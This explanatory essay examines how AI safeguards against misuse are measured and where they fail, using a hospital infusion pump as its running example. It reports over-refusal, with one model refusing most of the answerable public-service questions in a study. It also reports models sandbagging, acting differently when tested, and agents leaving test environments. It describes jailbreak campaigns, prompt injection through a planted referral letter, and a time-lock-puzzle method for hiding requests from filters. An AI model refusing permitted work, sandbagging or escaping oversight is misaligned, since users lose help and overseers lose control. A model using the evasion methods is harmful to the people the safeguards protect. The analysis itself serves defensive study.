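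The forecasts work as an early warning, but they don't set an upper bound on the risk. The longest covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test set, and a forecast for a service with billions of requests would have to extrapolate much further. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale but haven't shown it. They also drew the test prompts and the later ones from the same source, and note that real attackers may adapt to the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* has the same limitation. It estimates the share $F$ of prompts whose risk is below some threshold, then gives the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds it as $1-F^n$. The new prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts and were only a little over twice as numerous.

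### The cost of refusing too much

A developer can raise the refusal rate on harmful requests by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, so the rate means little without the number of false refusals. For example, a safety classifier blocks requests that score above a threshold. Because the scores of harmless and harmful requests overlap, lowering the threshold makes the classifier miss fewer harmful requests but block more harmless ones.

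False refusals can far outnumber correct ones because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 10,000 out of a billion daily requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of those but blocks 1% of harmless requests. It misses 100 harmful requests and blocks about 10 million harmless ones. Only about one in a thousand blocked requests is harmful.

Anthropic controls this trade-off by widening or narrowing its safety margin, which it made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In biology, it went much further and blocked almost all queries at launch. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, so users still got an answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of rerouted requests by about 85% in the company's own tests.

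Anthropic achieved that improvement at least partly by rewriting the rules that define harmful content and retraining the classifier on new data. Unlike moving the threshold, these changes can reduce both kinds of error at once. On missed harmful requests, the company said only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, meaning research with both beneficial and harmful applications. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much protection, if any, Anthropic gave up to reduce false alarms. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the other model.

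Developers also disagree about what to refuse. In *The Harness Is the Contract*, Kereopa-Yorke, Lewis and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 146 questions about public services in South Australia, such as court procedure and bushfire preparation. The models should have refused 16 of them. GPT-5.4-mini refused 2 questions in total, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 142. Opus's published accuracy score implies that it refused all 16 questions it should have refused and 126 it should have answered, so a test containing only those 16 would have given it a perfect score.

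For each pair of models, the researchers divided the number of questions that both refused by the number that at least one refused. The average was 0.186, so when at least one model in a pair refused a question, both did less than a fifth of the time on average. The overlap is low partly because some models refused far more questions than others. GPT-5.4-mini refused two and Opus refused 142, so that pair could score at most 0.014. Still, a hospital that replaced one model with another could find that different questions go unanswered.

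Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also wrapped each model in a program that supplied rules and approved sources and required a structured answer. Opus refused 92.9% of the low-risk questions without the wrapper and none with it. Average agreement between models rose to 0.326, but the wrapper's instructions drew partly on the benchmark's own labels, which gave hints on some questions. On the 103 questions without such hints, agreement was about 18% lower with the wrapper. The drop in Opus's false refusals is more convincing, since the low-risk questions came with no hint about whether to refuse.

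### Adding up several safeguards

Since no single safeguard is reliable enough, developers stack them. Suppose a model's trained refusal, a classifier that reads requests and a classifier that reads answers each miss 1% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, all three miss the same request with probability:

$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001$$

This is the one-in-a-million rate that would take three million clean trials to establish directly, and here a few hundred trials of each safeguard seem to be enough. But the multiplication is only valid if the failures are independent. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause that defeats all three, such as a jailbreak that works on every model trained in a similar way. With $p = 0.01$ and a shared fraction $\beta = 0.1$, the probability becomes:

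$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^3 = 0.001 + 0.0000007 \approx 0.001$$

The stack now fails on one in a thousand dangerous requests, a thousand times more often than before. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly change that rate.

Safeguards can also fail together without sharing a fault. As Littlewood and Strigini explain, some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose that 1% of dangerous requests are well disguised, and that each of three safeguards misses 90% of these but only 0.1% of the rest. Each safeguard still misses about 1% overall. But all three miss a disguised request with probability $0.9^3$, or 73%, so together they miss about 0.7% of all dangerous requests, which is only slightly better than one safeguard alone.

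Experiments with ordinary software support this. Butler and Finelli describe a study by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of the same program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that using several versions gives some gain in reliability over using one. So stacking helps, but multiplying the failure rates is not a sound way to calculate how much.

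Testers also cannot easily establish that versions fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they really fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably still show no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent.

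It makes more sense to ask what could defeat each safeguard and look for overlaps. In the infusion pump, a disguised request might get past both the model's refusal and a classifier, but not the software ceiling or the motor's top speed. A wrong entry in the patient's record could defeat both the model's refusal and the software ceiling. If the record gives a child's weight as 80 kilograms instead of 8, the model will propose a rate ten times too high, and the software, which calculates its ceiling from the same weight, will allow it. The motor's top speed doesn't depend on the record, but if the pump also serves adults, the motor must be fast enough to give the child an adult's dose.

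## The attackers a guarantee has to survive

If the hospital record lists a child's weight as ten times the true figure, the cause may be a typing error or someone who wants to hurt the child. If it is an attacker, the risk depends on what else that person can do. Someone who can edit only the record can defeat a ceiling calculated from the weight, but can't make the pump's motor turn faster. Almost every safeguard fails against some attacker, so a guarantee needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what he can see and change, and what resources he has.

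Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) has an unusually explicit threat model. It lists seven ways someone might get a model's help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. An attacker might use a jailbreak published online, discover one themselves, or buy one. They might pose as one of the vetted customers whom Anthropic exempts from its classifiers, or steal such a customer's access key. They might steal the model's weights, or use a stolen copy that someone else has shared. Or they might piece together what they need from harmless-looking questions. Anthropic considered the public jailbreak the most likely route and the others unlikely. It decided that its safeguards had to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths, but did not have to be "100% effective".

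Anthropic also assumed that the attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It expected a good public jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in five to ten, which would be a serious nuisance to someone with a long project. But an attacker who wants an infusion pump to deliver a lethal dose needs only one wrong rate, so a hospital that uses Anthropic's classifiers can't also rely on its conclusion.

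The table below shows which of the pump's safeguards would still work against eight attackers, assuming the limits have no bugs and engineers set the ceilings correctly.

| Attacker | Trained refusal | Classifier | Software limit | Hardware limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary user** who types requests | Usually works | Usually works | Holds | Holds |
| **Persistent expert** who writes prompts | Fails | Fails after hours or days of work | Holds | Holds |
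| **Third party** who plants text for the model to read | Can fail | Can fail | Holds if it doesn't rely on that text | Holds |
| **Insider** who can change settings | Can fail | He can switch it off | He can raise the ceiling | Holds |
| **Holder of the weights** who runs his own copy | He can remove it | Absent from his copy | Absent from his copy, but still protects the hospital's pump | Still protects the hospital's pump |
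| **Holder of the hardware** | He can bypass the model | He can bypass it | He can replace the program | Fails, given tools and time |
| **The model itself**, pursuing another goal | Can't be relied on | May miss a disguised plan | Holds if the model can't alter it | Holds |
| **Lawful owner** who wants the limit gone | He can change the model | He can switch it off | Holds only if someone else controls it | He can modify or replace the pump |

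Attackers lower in the table are not always more dangerous. A thief with the weights can do anything with his own copy, but a dishonest technician is a greater threat to the pump on the ward.

### People who can only write prompts

Ordinary users can change only the wording of their requests. Refusal training and classifiers stop most of their harmful requests, although they can copy jailbreaks that others have published. In 2025, Anthropic said that many such jailbreaks worked on most models without classifiers.

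A persistent expert has the same access but more skill, time and software. Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop such an attacker from finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's output. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a model generate training examples of each. They then translated and reworded the examples and added known jailbreak styles. The output classifier scores the answer after every token, so it can stop it partway through.

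In the first test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

This prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers built a more lenient version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations.

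Anthropic then invited the public to try to jailbreak the system. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post with the same title as the paper, reports that the system withstood five days of attempts before four participants got answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The participants had advantages that a real attacker would lack, because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the test.

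*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Its main classifier reads the answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless on its own. To save money, the system first checks every conversation with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers the model has already produced while writing. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the main classifier, and the system then combines their scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores overlapped less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, which makes the probe a better second layer than another classifier would be.

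According to Anthropic, the new system adds about 1% to the computation required and refuses 0.05% of traffic, an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. However, Cunningham and colleagues measured a later version of the old design that refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop seems to have come before the redesign.

Paid testers made 198,000 attempts on the new system over about 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got more than five of the eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No attack got all eight answered in that much detail. The old design had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, nearly four times the rate. But a single vulnerability is weak evidence that the new system is better. At the old rate, testers would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would still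 find one or none about 12% of the time.

Such results depend a lot on who does the testing. In an intermediate version, paid testers found no jailbreak that answered all the questions at close to full detail, but experts outside the bounty program did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Cost as a measure of strength

Since experts can eventually get past these safeguards, testers often report how much work it took. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a known jailbreak that worked across biological misuse requests on the earlier system, but had to spend more than seven hours inventing a new one for the later system. That is a real improvement, but the institute had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

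The improvement is also uneven. Davies, who leads the institute's team of testers, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that defences held for about five hours against biological misuse but only 10 minutes against other harmful content. Companies have put much of their effort into biology. A hospital that reads about a seven-hour defence should therefore ask whether it covers drug rates.

The pattern has continued with newer models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. A jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 took hours to find, and extending it to longer work with tools took days.

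Testers can also express the effort in dollars. The research nonprofit FAR.AI tried 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations of publicly documented techniques on each of four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding one by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 and put the cost for those above $14,200. That figure is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak if one exists (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

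The UK institute found a jailbreak for Fable 5, although CNAS doesn't describe it as universal. This result and FAR.AI's can both be right. FAR.AI used only published techniques, while the institute's experts can invent their own, and FAR.AI may have tested later safeguards. But a buyer who saw only FAR.AI's result might wrongly conclude that nobody had broken the model.

The number of hours also depends on who is counted. According to Anthropic's safeguards report, the four people who got answers to all eight questions in the public test each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. That average leaves out everyone who failed. The 339 participants who got at least one answer spent about 3,700 hours in total, or 925 hours for each person who got all eight. A company worried about a skilled attacker should use the 50-hour figure, since the 925-hour figure better describes a crowd of mixed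 ability.

Cost is a sensible measure when the attacker has a budget and other options. Someone who would gain $1,000 from a jailbreak has no reason to spend $5,000 finding it. Anthropic's bounty, which pays up to $26,000, also gives an expert a reason to report a jailbreak rather than sell it. The company calculates that the maximum comes to $520 an hour for 50 hours' work, but acknowledges that the scheme could fail if other buyers pay more.

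A jailbreak can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with two known jailbreaks. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. Because the loss varied so much, they expect attackers to find jailbreaks that weaken the model less.

Defenders can make an attacker keep looking for new jailbreaks by repairing the weaknesses he finds, but they can respond only to jailbreaks they know about. In an Anthropic experiment, training a classifier on variations of earlier jailbreaks cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though deployment could take days. It also raised the false alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

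Companies now include this kind of effort when they rate how serious a jailbreak is. A draft scale from Anthropic adds scores for how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a similar scale with four scores from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak gets zero for ease of discovery if it takes months of specialist work to find, or if a trusted person keeps it secret. That is a reasonable way to decide what to fix first, but the jailbreak still works for anyone who has it.

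Making a jailbreak expensive to find does not guarantee that attackers will fail, mainly because only the first attacker has to pay for the search. An expert who spends $5,000 finding one can recover the money by selling it to 1,000 people for $5 each. Better software can also automate more of the search. The UK institute's testers already use a program that sends thousands of prompts automatically, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Some attackers, such as a hostile government, may not care about the price.

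### Text from someone else

An attacker can reach the model without talking to it, by planting instructions in something it will read, such as a web page or, in the pump's case, a referral letter. This is called prompt injection. The model receives the nurse's request and the letter as one series of tokens, and may follow an instruction that she never gave. Checking who the nurse is doesn't help, because she may be honest. Trained refusal and classifiers can also miss the attack, because the planted instruction may look like routine work. For example, "Use the adult protocol" would be dangerous in a child's letter, even though it is harmless in most others.

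The UK AI Security Institute reports that a test of AI agents, run with the security company Gray Swan, identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. This shows that the problem is common, but we can't calculate how often attacks succeed without knowing the number of attempts. A success rate would also need to specify the number of tries per attack, because an attacker can plant the same text in many letters and wait for one to work.

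A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. In data from the institute's public agent-security competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to the work developers put into them.

A software ceiling survives this attack if it takes the child's weight from a record the attacker can't edit, rather than from the letter. But if a clerk or the model copies the weight from the letter into the record, the attacker can change the ceiling by changing the letter. So the threat model has to cover everyone who can write to the record, including people who have never used the pump.

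### People who can change the system

An insider can alter settings as well as text. At the hospital, the insider could be a technician who is allowed to switch off a classifier or raise the software ceiling. The motor's top speed still limits him, unless he can also open the case. The hospital can require two people to approve a change, so that one dishonest technician cannot make it alone. An outsider who steals the technician's password has the same powers, so the two approvals should not depend on the same password system.

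Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its classifiers because they have legitimate work that the classifiers would block. This creates a similar risk, since a thief who gets an exempt customer's key can get past the classifiers without a jailbreak. Anthropic monitors these accounts and looks for leaked keys, but it may catch a thief only after he has received some answers.

Someone who holds the weights can run the model on his own computers without the developer's classifiers and access controls. The UK institute reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusal from a model with open weights. The developer can't repair that copy afterwards. Anthropic believes that its security makes theft very difficult for most attackers, but many developers publish their weights. In 2025, the institute put open models only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. An attacker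 who can't steal a closed model may therefore be able to wait for an equally capable open one, unless developers can keep the dangerous knowledge out of its weights. None of this gives him control of the hospital's pump, and if he finds a way to send it commands, the ceiling still applies to them.

Someone with physical access to the pump can replace its software, disconnect a sensor or fit a faster motor. Seals and locks slow him down and may reveal what he did, though physical attacks can defeat even some chips designed to resist them. But a hospital gains little by making the pump resist someone who is alone with it and the patient, because he could more easily do the same harm by injecting the drug by hand. Tamper resistance is more useful against someone who can reach pumps in a warehouse, because he could harm hundreds of patients without having access to any of them.

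### The model and the owner

A model might also pursue a goal that conflicts with its instructions. Such a model can change whatever its tools and permissions allow, and it can write text meant to mislead a classifier or persuade a technician. Trained refusal offers little protection, because the training that was supposed to make the model decline has failed. Earlier tests may not reveal this failure, because models can "sandbag", or deliberately perform worse than they could. In the UK institute's experiments, some did so when told to.

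The institute searched more than 2,700 records of its tests and found no model that stated an intention to sandbag on its own initiative. In a few cases, though, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The institute also tested the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. The best success rate on simplified tasks rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously, but its data end in October 2025, before the 2026 incidents in which agents left their test environments.

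Models have since become far more capable of attacking software. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had completed the institute's hardest simulated network attack in just over five hours without human help. The network had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show how the model would perform against a well-defended hospital. It does suggest that a software limit should have code simple enough to check and should run on a separate machine that the model can't log in to or reconfigure. A model that can only send a proposed rate to that machine has much less to attack than one with a password for the whole network.

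The lawful owner is the hardest attacker to plan for because the owner may have a good reason to exceed the limit. A hospital might want to exceed a pump's ceiling for a patient who needs an unusual dose, or its staff might just be tired of alarms. The hospital can change the settings, open the case or buy another pump. A technical limit can constrain the hospital only if someone else controls part of the system, such as a manufacturer that must approve any change to the ceiling, and even then the hospital needs a reason not to buy a different pump. AI developers are in the same position with their own safeguards. Anthropic decides how wide to make Fable 5's safety margin, and the classifier can't prevent the company from narrowing it.

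An owner who can't remove a limit also can't correct it. If the manufacturer sets the limit too low, a doctor may need to exceed it in an emergency at night, when nobody at the manufacturer is answering the phone.

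## Which rules can be enforced without error

A hospital that knows which attackers it faces still has to decide what its safeguards should forbid. Engineers can enforce a rule such as "the motor must never exceed 20 revolutions a minute" without error, but nobody knows how to do that for "the model must never give advice that harms a patient." Mathematicians have proved that no program can enforce some rules that judge a text by what it means or does without making errors.

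The difficulty, as with refusal rates, is in stopping everything forbidden while letting through everything permitted.

### Guards that read finished outputs

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) works out when a program can enforce a policy without error. A policy is a set of forbidden texts. A generator is any program that turns a prompt and some random numbers into text, so language models are generators. A guard is a program that reads the prompt and the finished output and always answers "block" or "pass". It is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both.

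The main theorem assumes that the generator could produce any finite text, given the right prompt and random numbers. Under this assumption, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine in finite time, for any text, whether the policy forbids it.

For the first half of the proof, an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. For the other half, suppose that someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a certain text. The guard also needs a prompt, so she runs the generator on one combination of prompt and random numbers after another until it produces that text. The search must end, because the generator can produce every text. She then gives the guard the prompt and the text, and its output shows whether the policy forbids the text. This procedure is an algorithm that decides the policy,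 so an exact guard can't exist if no algorithm decides the policy.

Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many texts. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. If the guard is sound, all its errors are permitted texts that it blocks. Adding randomness doesn't help, because every randomised guard judges some text wrongly at least half the time.

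The work is a preprint, but it relies on theorems that Gödel, Turing and Rice proved between the 1930s and 1950s, and the steps above are nearly the whole proof.

### A rule against deleting files

Suppose a model writes programs for a hospital's computers, and the hospital wants a guard that blocks every program that would delete files when run and allows all the others. A guard that searches for the delete command would wrongly block a program that contains the command but never runs it. To make no errors, the guard would have to determine what each program will do when run.

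Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run for ever. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of H's answer. D would run for ever if H's answer was "finishes" and finish if H's answer was "runs for ever", so H would be wrong about D.

The hospital's guard would have to do what H can't. Take any program P and write a new program Q that works in two steps:

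1. Run P in a simulation that can't touch any real files.
2. If P finishes, delete a file.

For any program P, we can write a program Q that deletes a file if P finishes and otherwise does nothing. A guard that could correctly determine whether each such Q deletes the file would also determine whether any given P finishes, which no program can do for every P. Amer and colleagues prove the same impossibility for every rule that depends only on the actions a program performs, as long as the rule forbids some programs and permits others.

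A guard could confirm that a program is dangerous by running it in a simulation until it tries to delete something. But if the program has run for a year without trying to, the guard still can't rule out that it will later.

Small changes to a rule can move it from one side of the line to the other, as the table shows.

| The rule forbids | Decidable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that contain a listed phrase | Yes | A program can search for the phrase |
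| False statements about whole numbers that use only addition | Yes | An algorithm can settle every such statement |
| False statements that also use multiplication | No | It follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem |
| Programs that delete a file in their first million steps | Yes | The guard can simulate a million steps and look |
| Programs that ever delete a file | No | The guard would have to know whether any program finishes |

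Suppose the hospital lets the programs run but adds a monitor that checks each action before the computer performs it and stops any program that is about to delete a file. The monitor can do this without having to predict whether P will finish. If P runs for ever, Q never reaches the point of deleting a file, and the monitor never intervenes. If P finishes, the monitor stops Q when it is about to delete a file. The hospital loses no files, and the monitor stops only programs that were about to break the rule.

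Amer and colleagues' second theorem gives the general condition. It treats a policy as a set of forbidden sequences of actions, and a sequence that breaks the rule stays forbidden whatever the program does next. An exact monitor exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given sequence is forbidden. For the rule against deletion, the algorithm only has to check whether the sequence contains a delete command.

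### What a monitor can't enforce

Monitors of this kind include firewalls and most of the protections in operating systems and hardware. Schneider (2000) showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that they can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which are rules that a program breaks at some definite point in a single run. Basin et al. (2012) restate this as two conditions. The sequence of actions must be enough to determine whether the program complied, and a run that complies must have complied at every earlier point too.

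One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. It allows everything before the first read, and after that it stops the program if it tries to send a message.

A hospital might ban its agent from sending anything after reading a patient record. The hospital wants the agent's messages to reveal nothing from the records, but no monitor can enforce exactly that. Suppose the agent sends the message "Room 4 is free". Whether this reveals that a patient has died depends on what the agent would have sent if the patient had lived, and the monitor can observe only what actually happened. The ban prevents the leak, but it also stops the agent from reminding someone about an appointment.

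A monitor that can only stop a program can't make anything happen. It can't enforce the rule "every patient eventually gets the drug", because no run breaks that rule at a definite point; the drug might still arrive. A run can break the rule "no patient waits more than 60 seconds" at a definite point, but stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. Schneider notes that the monitor could enforce a limit counted in the program's own steps, since a stopped program takes no more steps, but that would not help the patient. So such a monitor can keep an infusion pump below its ceiling but can't keep it running. Amer and colleagues note that monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce more rules.

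Even when a rule is of a kind that a monitor can enforce, the monitor works only if it can stop the program, the program can't alter it, and it sees every relevant action. The last condition is easy to miss. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it, and that the rule must cover them all. Similarly, a program can destroy a patient's record by overwriting the file with zeros instead of deleting it. A monitor that watches only the delete command would enforce its rule without error and still not prevent this.

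A limit can therefore enforce rules about the actions it monitors, and someone has to choose which actions to use as a proxy for the harm. In an infusion pump, motor speed is a good choice because the pump can deliver the drug only by turning the motor. But a speed that is right for an adult can be lethal for a child, so a monitor that measures only speed can't enforce "do not harm the patient".

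When a model answers a question in text, the only action a monitor can check is the delivery of the answer. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor then has no advantage over a guard, because it must determine whether the text is forbidden before letting it through. The same applies when an agent saves a program to disk, because saving a file is an ordinary action and the danger is in the file's contents. But another monitor on the computer that later runs the program can still block a forbidden deletion when the program attempts it.

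None of this proves that the rule against harmful advice is undecidable. The closest result in the preprint concerns an imaginary recipient who carries out any program it receives exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No person does that, and Amer and colleagues state that their result is not a theorem about persuasion. A more basic problem is that nobody has defined precisely which texts count as "advice that harms a patient". Two doctors could disagree about the same sentence, and then no guard could be exact for both.

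### What changes when outputs are finite

Real models can't produce texts of unlimited length, so the main theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. If a model stops at 512 tokens, as the models in Larsen's experiment did, and chooses each one from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possible full-length outputs is:

$$100{,}000^{512} = 10^{2560}$$

This number is finite, so a complete list of the forbidden outputs exists in principle, and a guard that looked up each output in the list would be exact. But the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms, so nobody could store it. Someone would also have to classify every entry correctly. Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can take a length limit and produce the correct guard for it.

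Real computers also have limited memory. A program that receives no outside input must therefore either finish or return to an earlier state and repeat forever, so a guard could learn what it does by running it. But even 100 bits of memory can be in $2^{100}$ states, so at a billion steps a second the guard might have to wait 40 trillion years. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge in *Position* (2024) that undecidability doesn't technically apply to real machines, but they point to malware detection as evidence that predicting what programs will do is hard in practice too.

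An exact guard for a particular rule may still need little computation. A phrase filter, for example, checks a text almost instantly. The theorem rules out a general method for undecidable policies but doesn't determine how much computation any one guard needs.

The theorem also sets no minimum error rate, because the infinitely many texts that a guard misjudges may almost never come up. Suppose that a finite collection of texts makes up more than 99.9% of a model's output. A guard that passes the permitted texts in this collection and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted output less than 0.1% of the time. Amer and colleagues show that a guard like this exists for every policy and any target error rate above zero, though building one would be impractical because someone would have to judge the whole collection. An attacker can search for the rare forbidden texts that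 a guard passes, so a low average error rate protects against attack only if the guard is sound and passes none.

Amer and colleagues also show that if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no algorithm can reliably tell from a guard's code whether the guard is sound. A guard might, for example, block a text unless some program P finishes within as many steps as the text has characters. If P never finishes, the guard blocks everything and is sound. If P finishes after 500 steps, the guard passes every text of 500 characters or more, including forbidden ones. To tell whether this guard is sound, an auditor would have to know whether P finishes. She may still be able to prove that a particular guard is sound, especially if its developer kept the code simple.

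### Gödel's theorem and the claim that every guardrail can fail

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the stronger claim that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past it. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. NIST then announced it in *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, and the trade press reported it under headlines such as Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

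The argument adapts a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It concerns statements of this form about a forbidden prompt $x$ and a number $n$:

> Every program that prints $x$ is more than $n$ bits long.

There are only finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. But there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always make one longer by adding harmless words. So there are infinitely many forbidden prompts that no program of $n$ bits or fewer prints.

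If a checker could verify a proof of the statement for one forbidden prompt, a programmer could write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof, and then prints the prompt it applies to. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus room to write down $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 20 bits if $n$ is a million. For large enough $n$, the program is shorter than $n$ bits, yet it prints a prompt that, according to the proof, no program that short can print. So the checker can never verify such a proof.

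This shows that the checker can't prove some true statements about how long a program must be to print a prompt. But a guard only has to determine whether the prompt is forbidden, and the proof doesn't show that this is ever impossible. Vassilev gives "x is an adversarial prompt" as an example of a truth to check, but proves the theorem using the statement about program length.

The theorem can apply to a rule that is easy to enforce. Suppose a hospital forbids every prompt that contains the word "morphine". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, and the checker will be unable to prove some facts about program length. But a phrase filter will still block every forbidden prompt. The proof also relies on searching through the forbidden prompts, which requires some way of recognising them.

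Vassilev's version for models with a finite context window (a limit on how much text the model can take in) has the same gap. It also allows for the case where programs of $n$ bits or fewer can print every forbidden prompt. The statement about length is then false, so no checker can verify it, and the theorem holds for a reason unrelated to guardrails.

The conclusion may be true of today's language models for other reasons. The UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, which is better evidence than the proof. That finding also supports NIST's practical advice to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when one succeeds. But nothing in the proof supports the idea that the right prompt can make an infusion pump exceed its top speed, which the headline might suggest if taken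 literally.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

Most filters are much smaller than the models they protect, because a large filter would be expensive and slow down every answer. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference in size can make some harmful prompts impossible for the filter to detect.

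Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of hiding a message that is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to open. The best-known kind hides the message behind the result of a calculation such as:

$$a^{2^t} \bmod N$$

Here $N$ is the product of two large primes. As far as anyone knows, a solver who doesn't know the primes has to square a number $t$ times in sequence, so using more computers doesn't speed this up. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

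An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that looks like a string of random digits. A small language model then uses these digits, instead of random numbers, to pick its words as it writes an ordinary-looking prompt, such as a question about gardening. The target model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the hidden request. A filter that is much faster than the target model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. Without the solution, it can't tell this prompt from a genuine question about gardening, so it can't block one and reliably pass the other.

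The theorem proves that a model that behaves this way could exist, but not that any model in use does. Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that some flaws that once looked artificial to cryptographers later caused real losses, such as the more than $60 million stolen in a 2016 attack on the Ethereum network. They also argue that an outside body that isn't allowed to inspect the model can't rely on filters alone, because the filters would have to work whatever the model was like inside. This is a good reason for a regulator to ask for access to the weights, but it is much less relevant to a hospital whose supplier has no reason to train a model to solve hidden puzzles.

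A later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), tests a cruder form of the attack by encoding 1,097 known jailbreaks. Llama Guard 2, a small filter, let through 34% of the originals and 88% of those in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. ShieldGemma let through 79% and 92%. But a filter could learn to block text in a Caesar cipher on sight because, unlike the gardening question, it looks like gibberish. For the attack to succeed, the model must also decode the request and answer it, and Ball and colleagues give only two examples of this, both with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

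The theorem covers only filters without access to the model's internals. Anthropic's newer system starts with a probe that reads numbers the model computes internally as it writes. If the model solved a puzzle, the solution might show up in those numbers, but the probe would still have to detect it.

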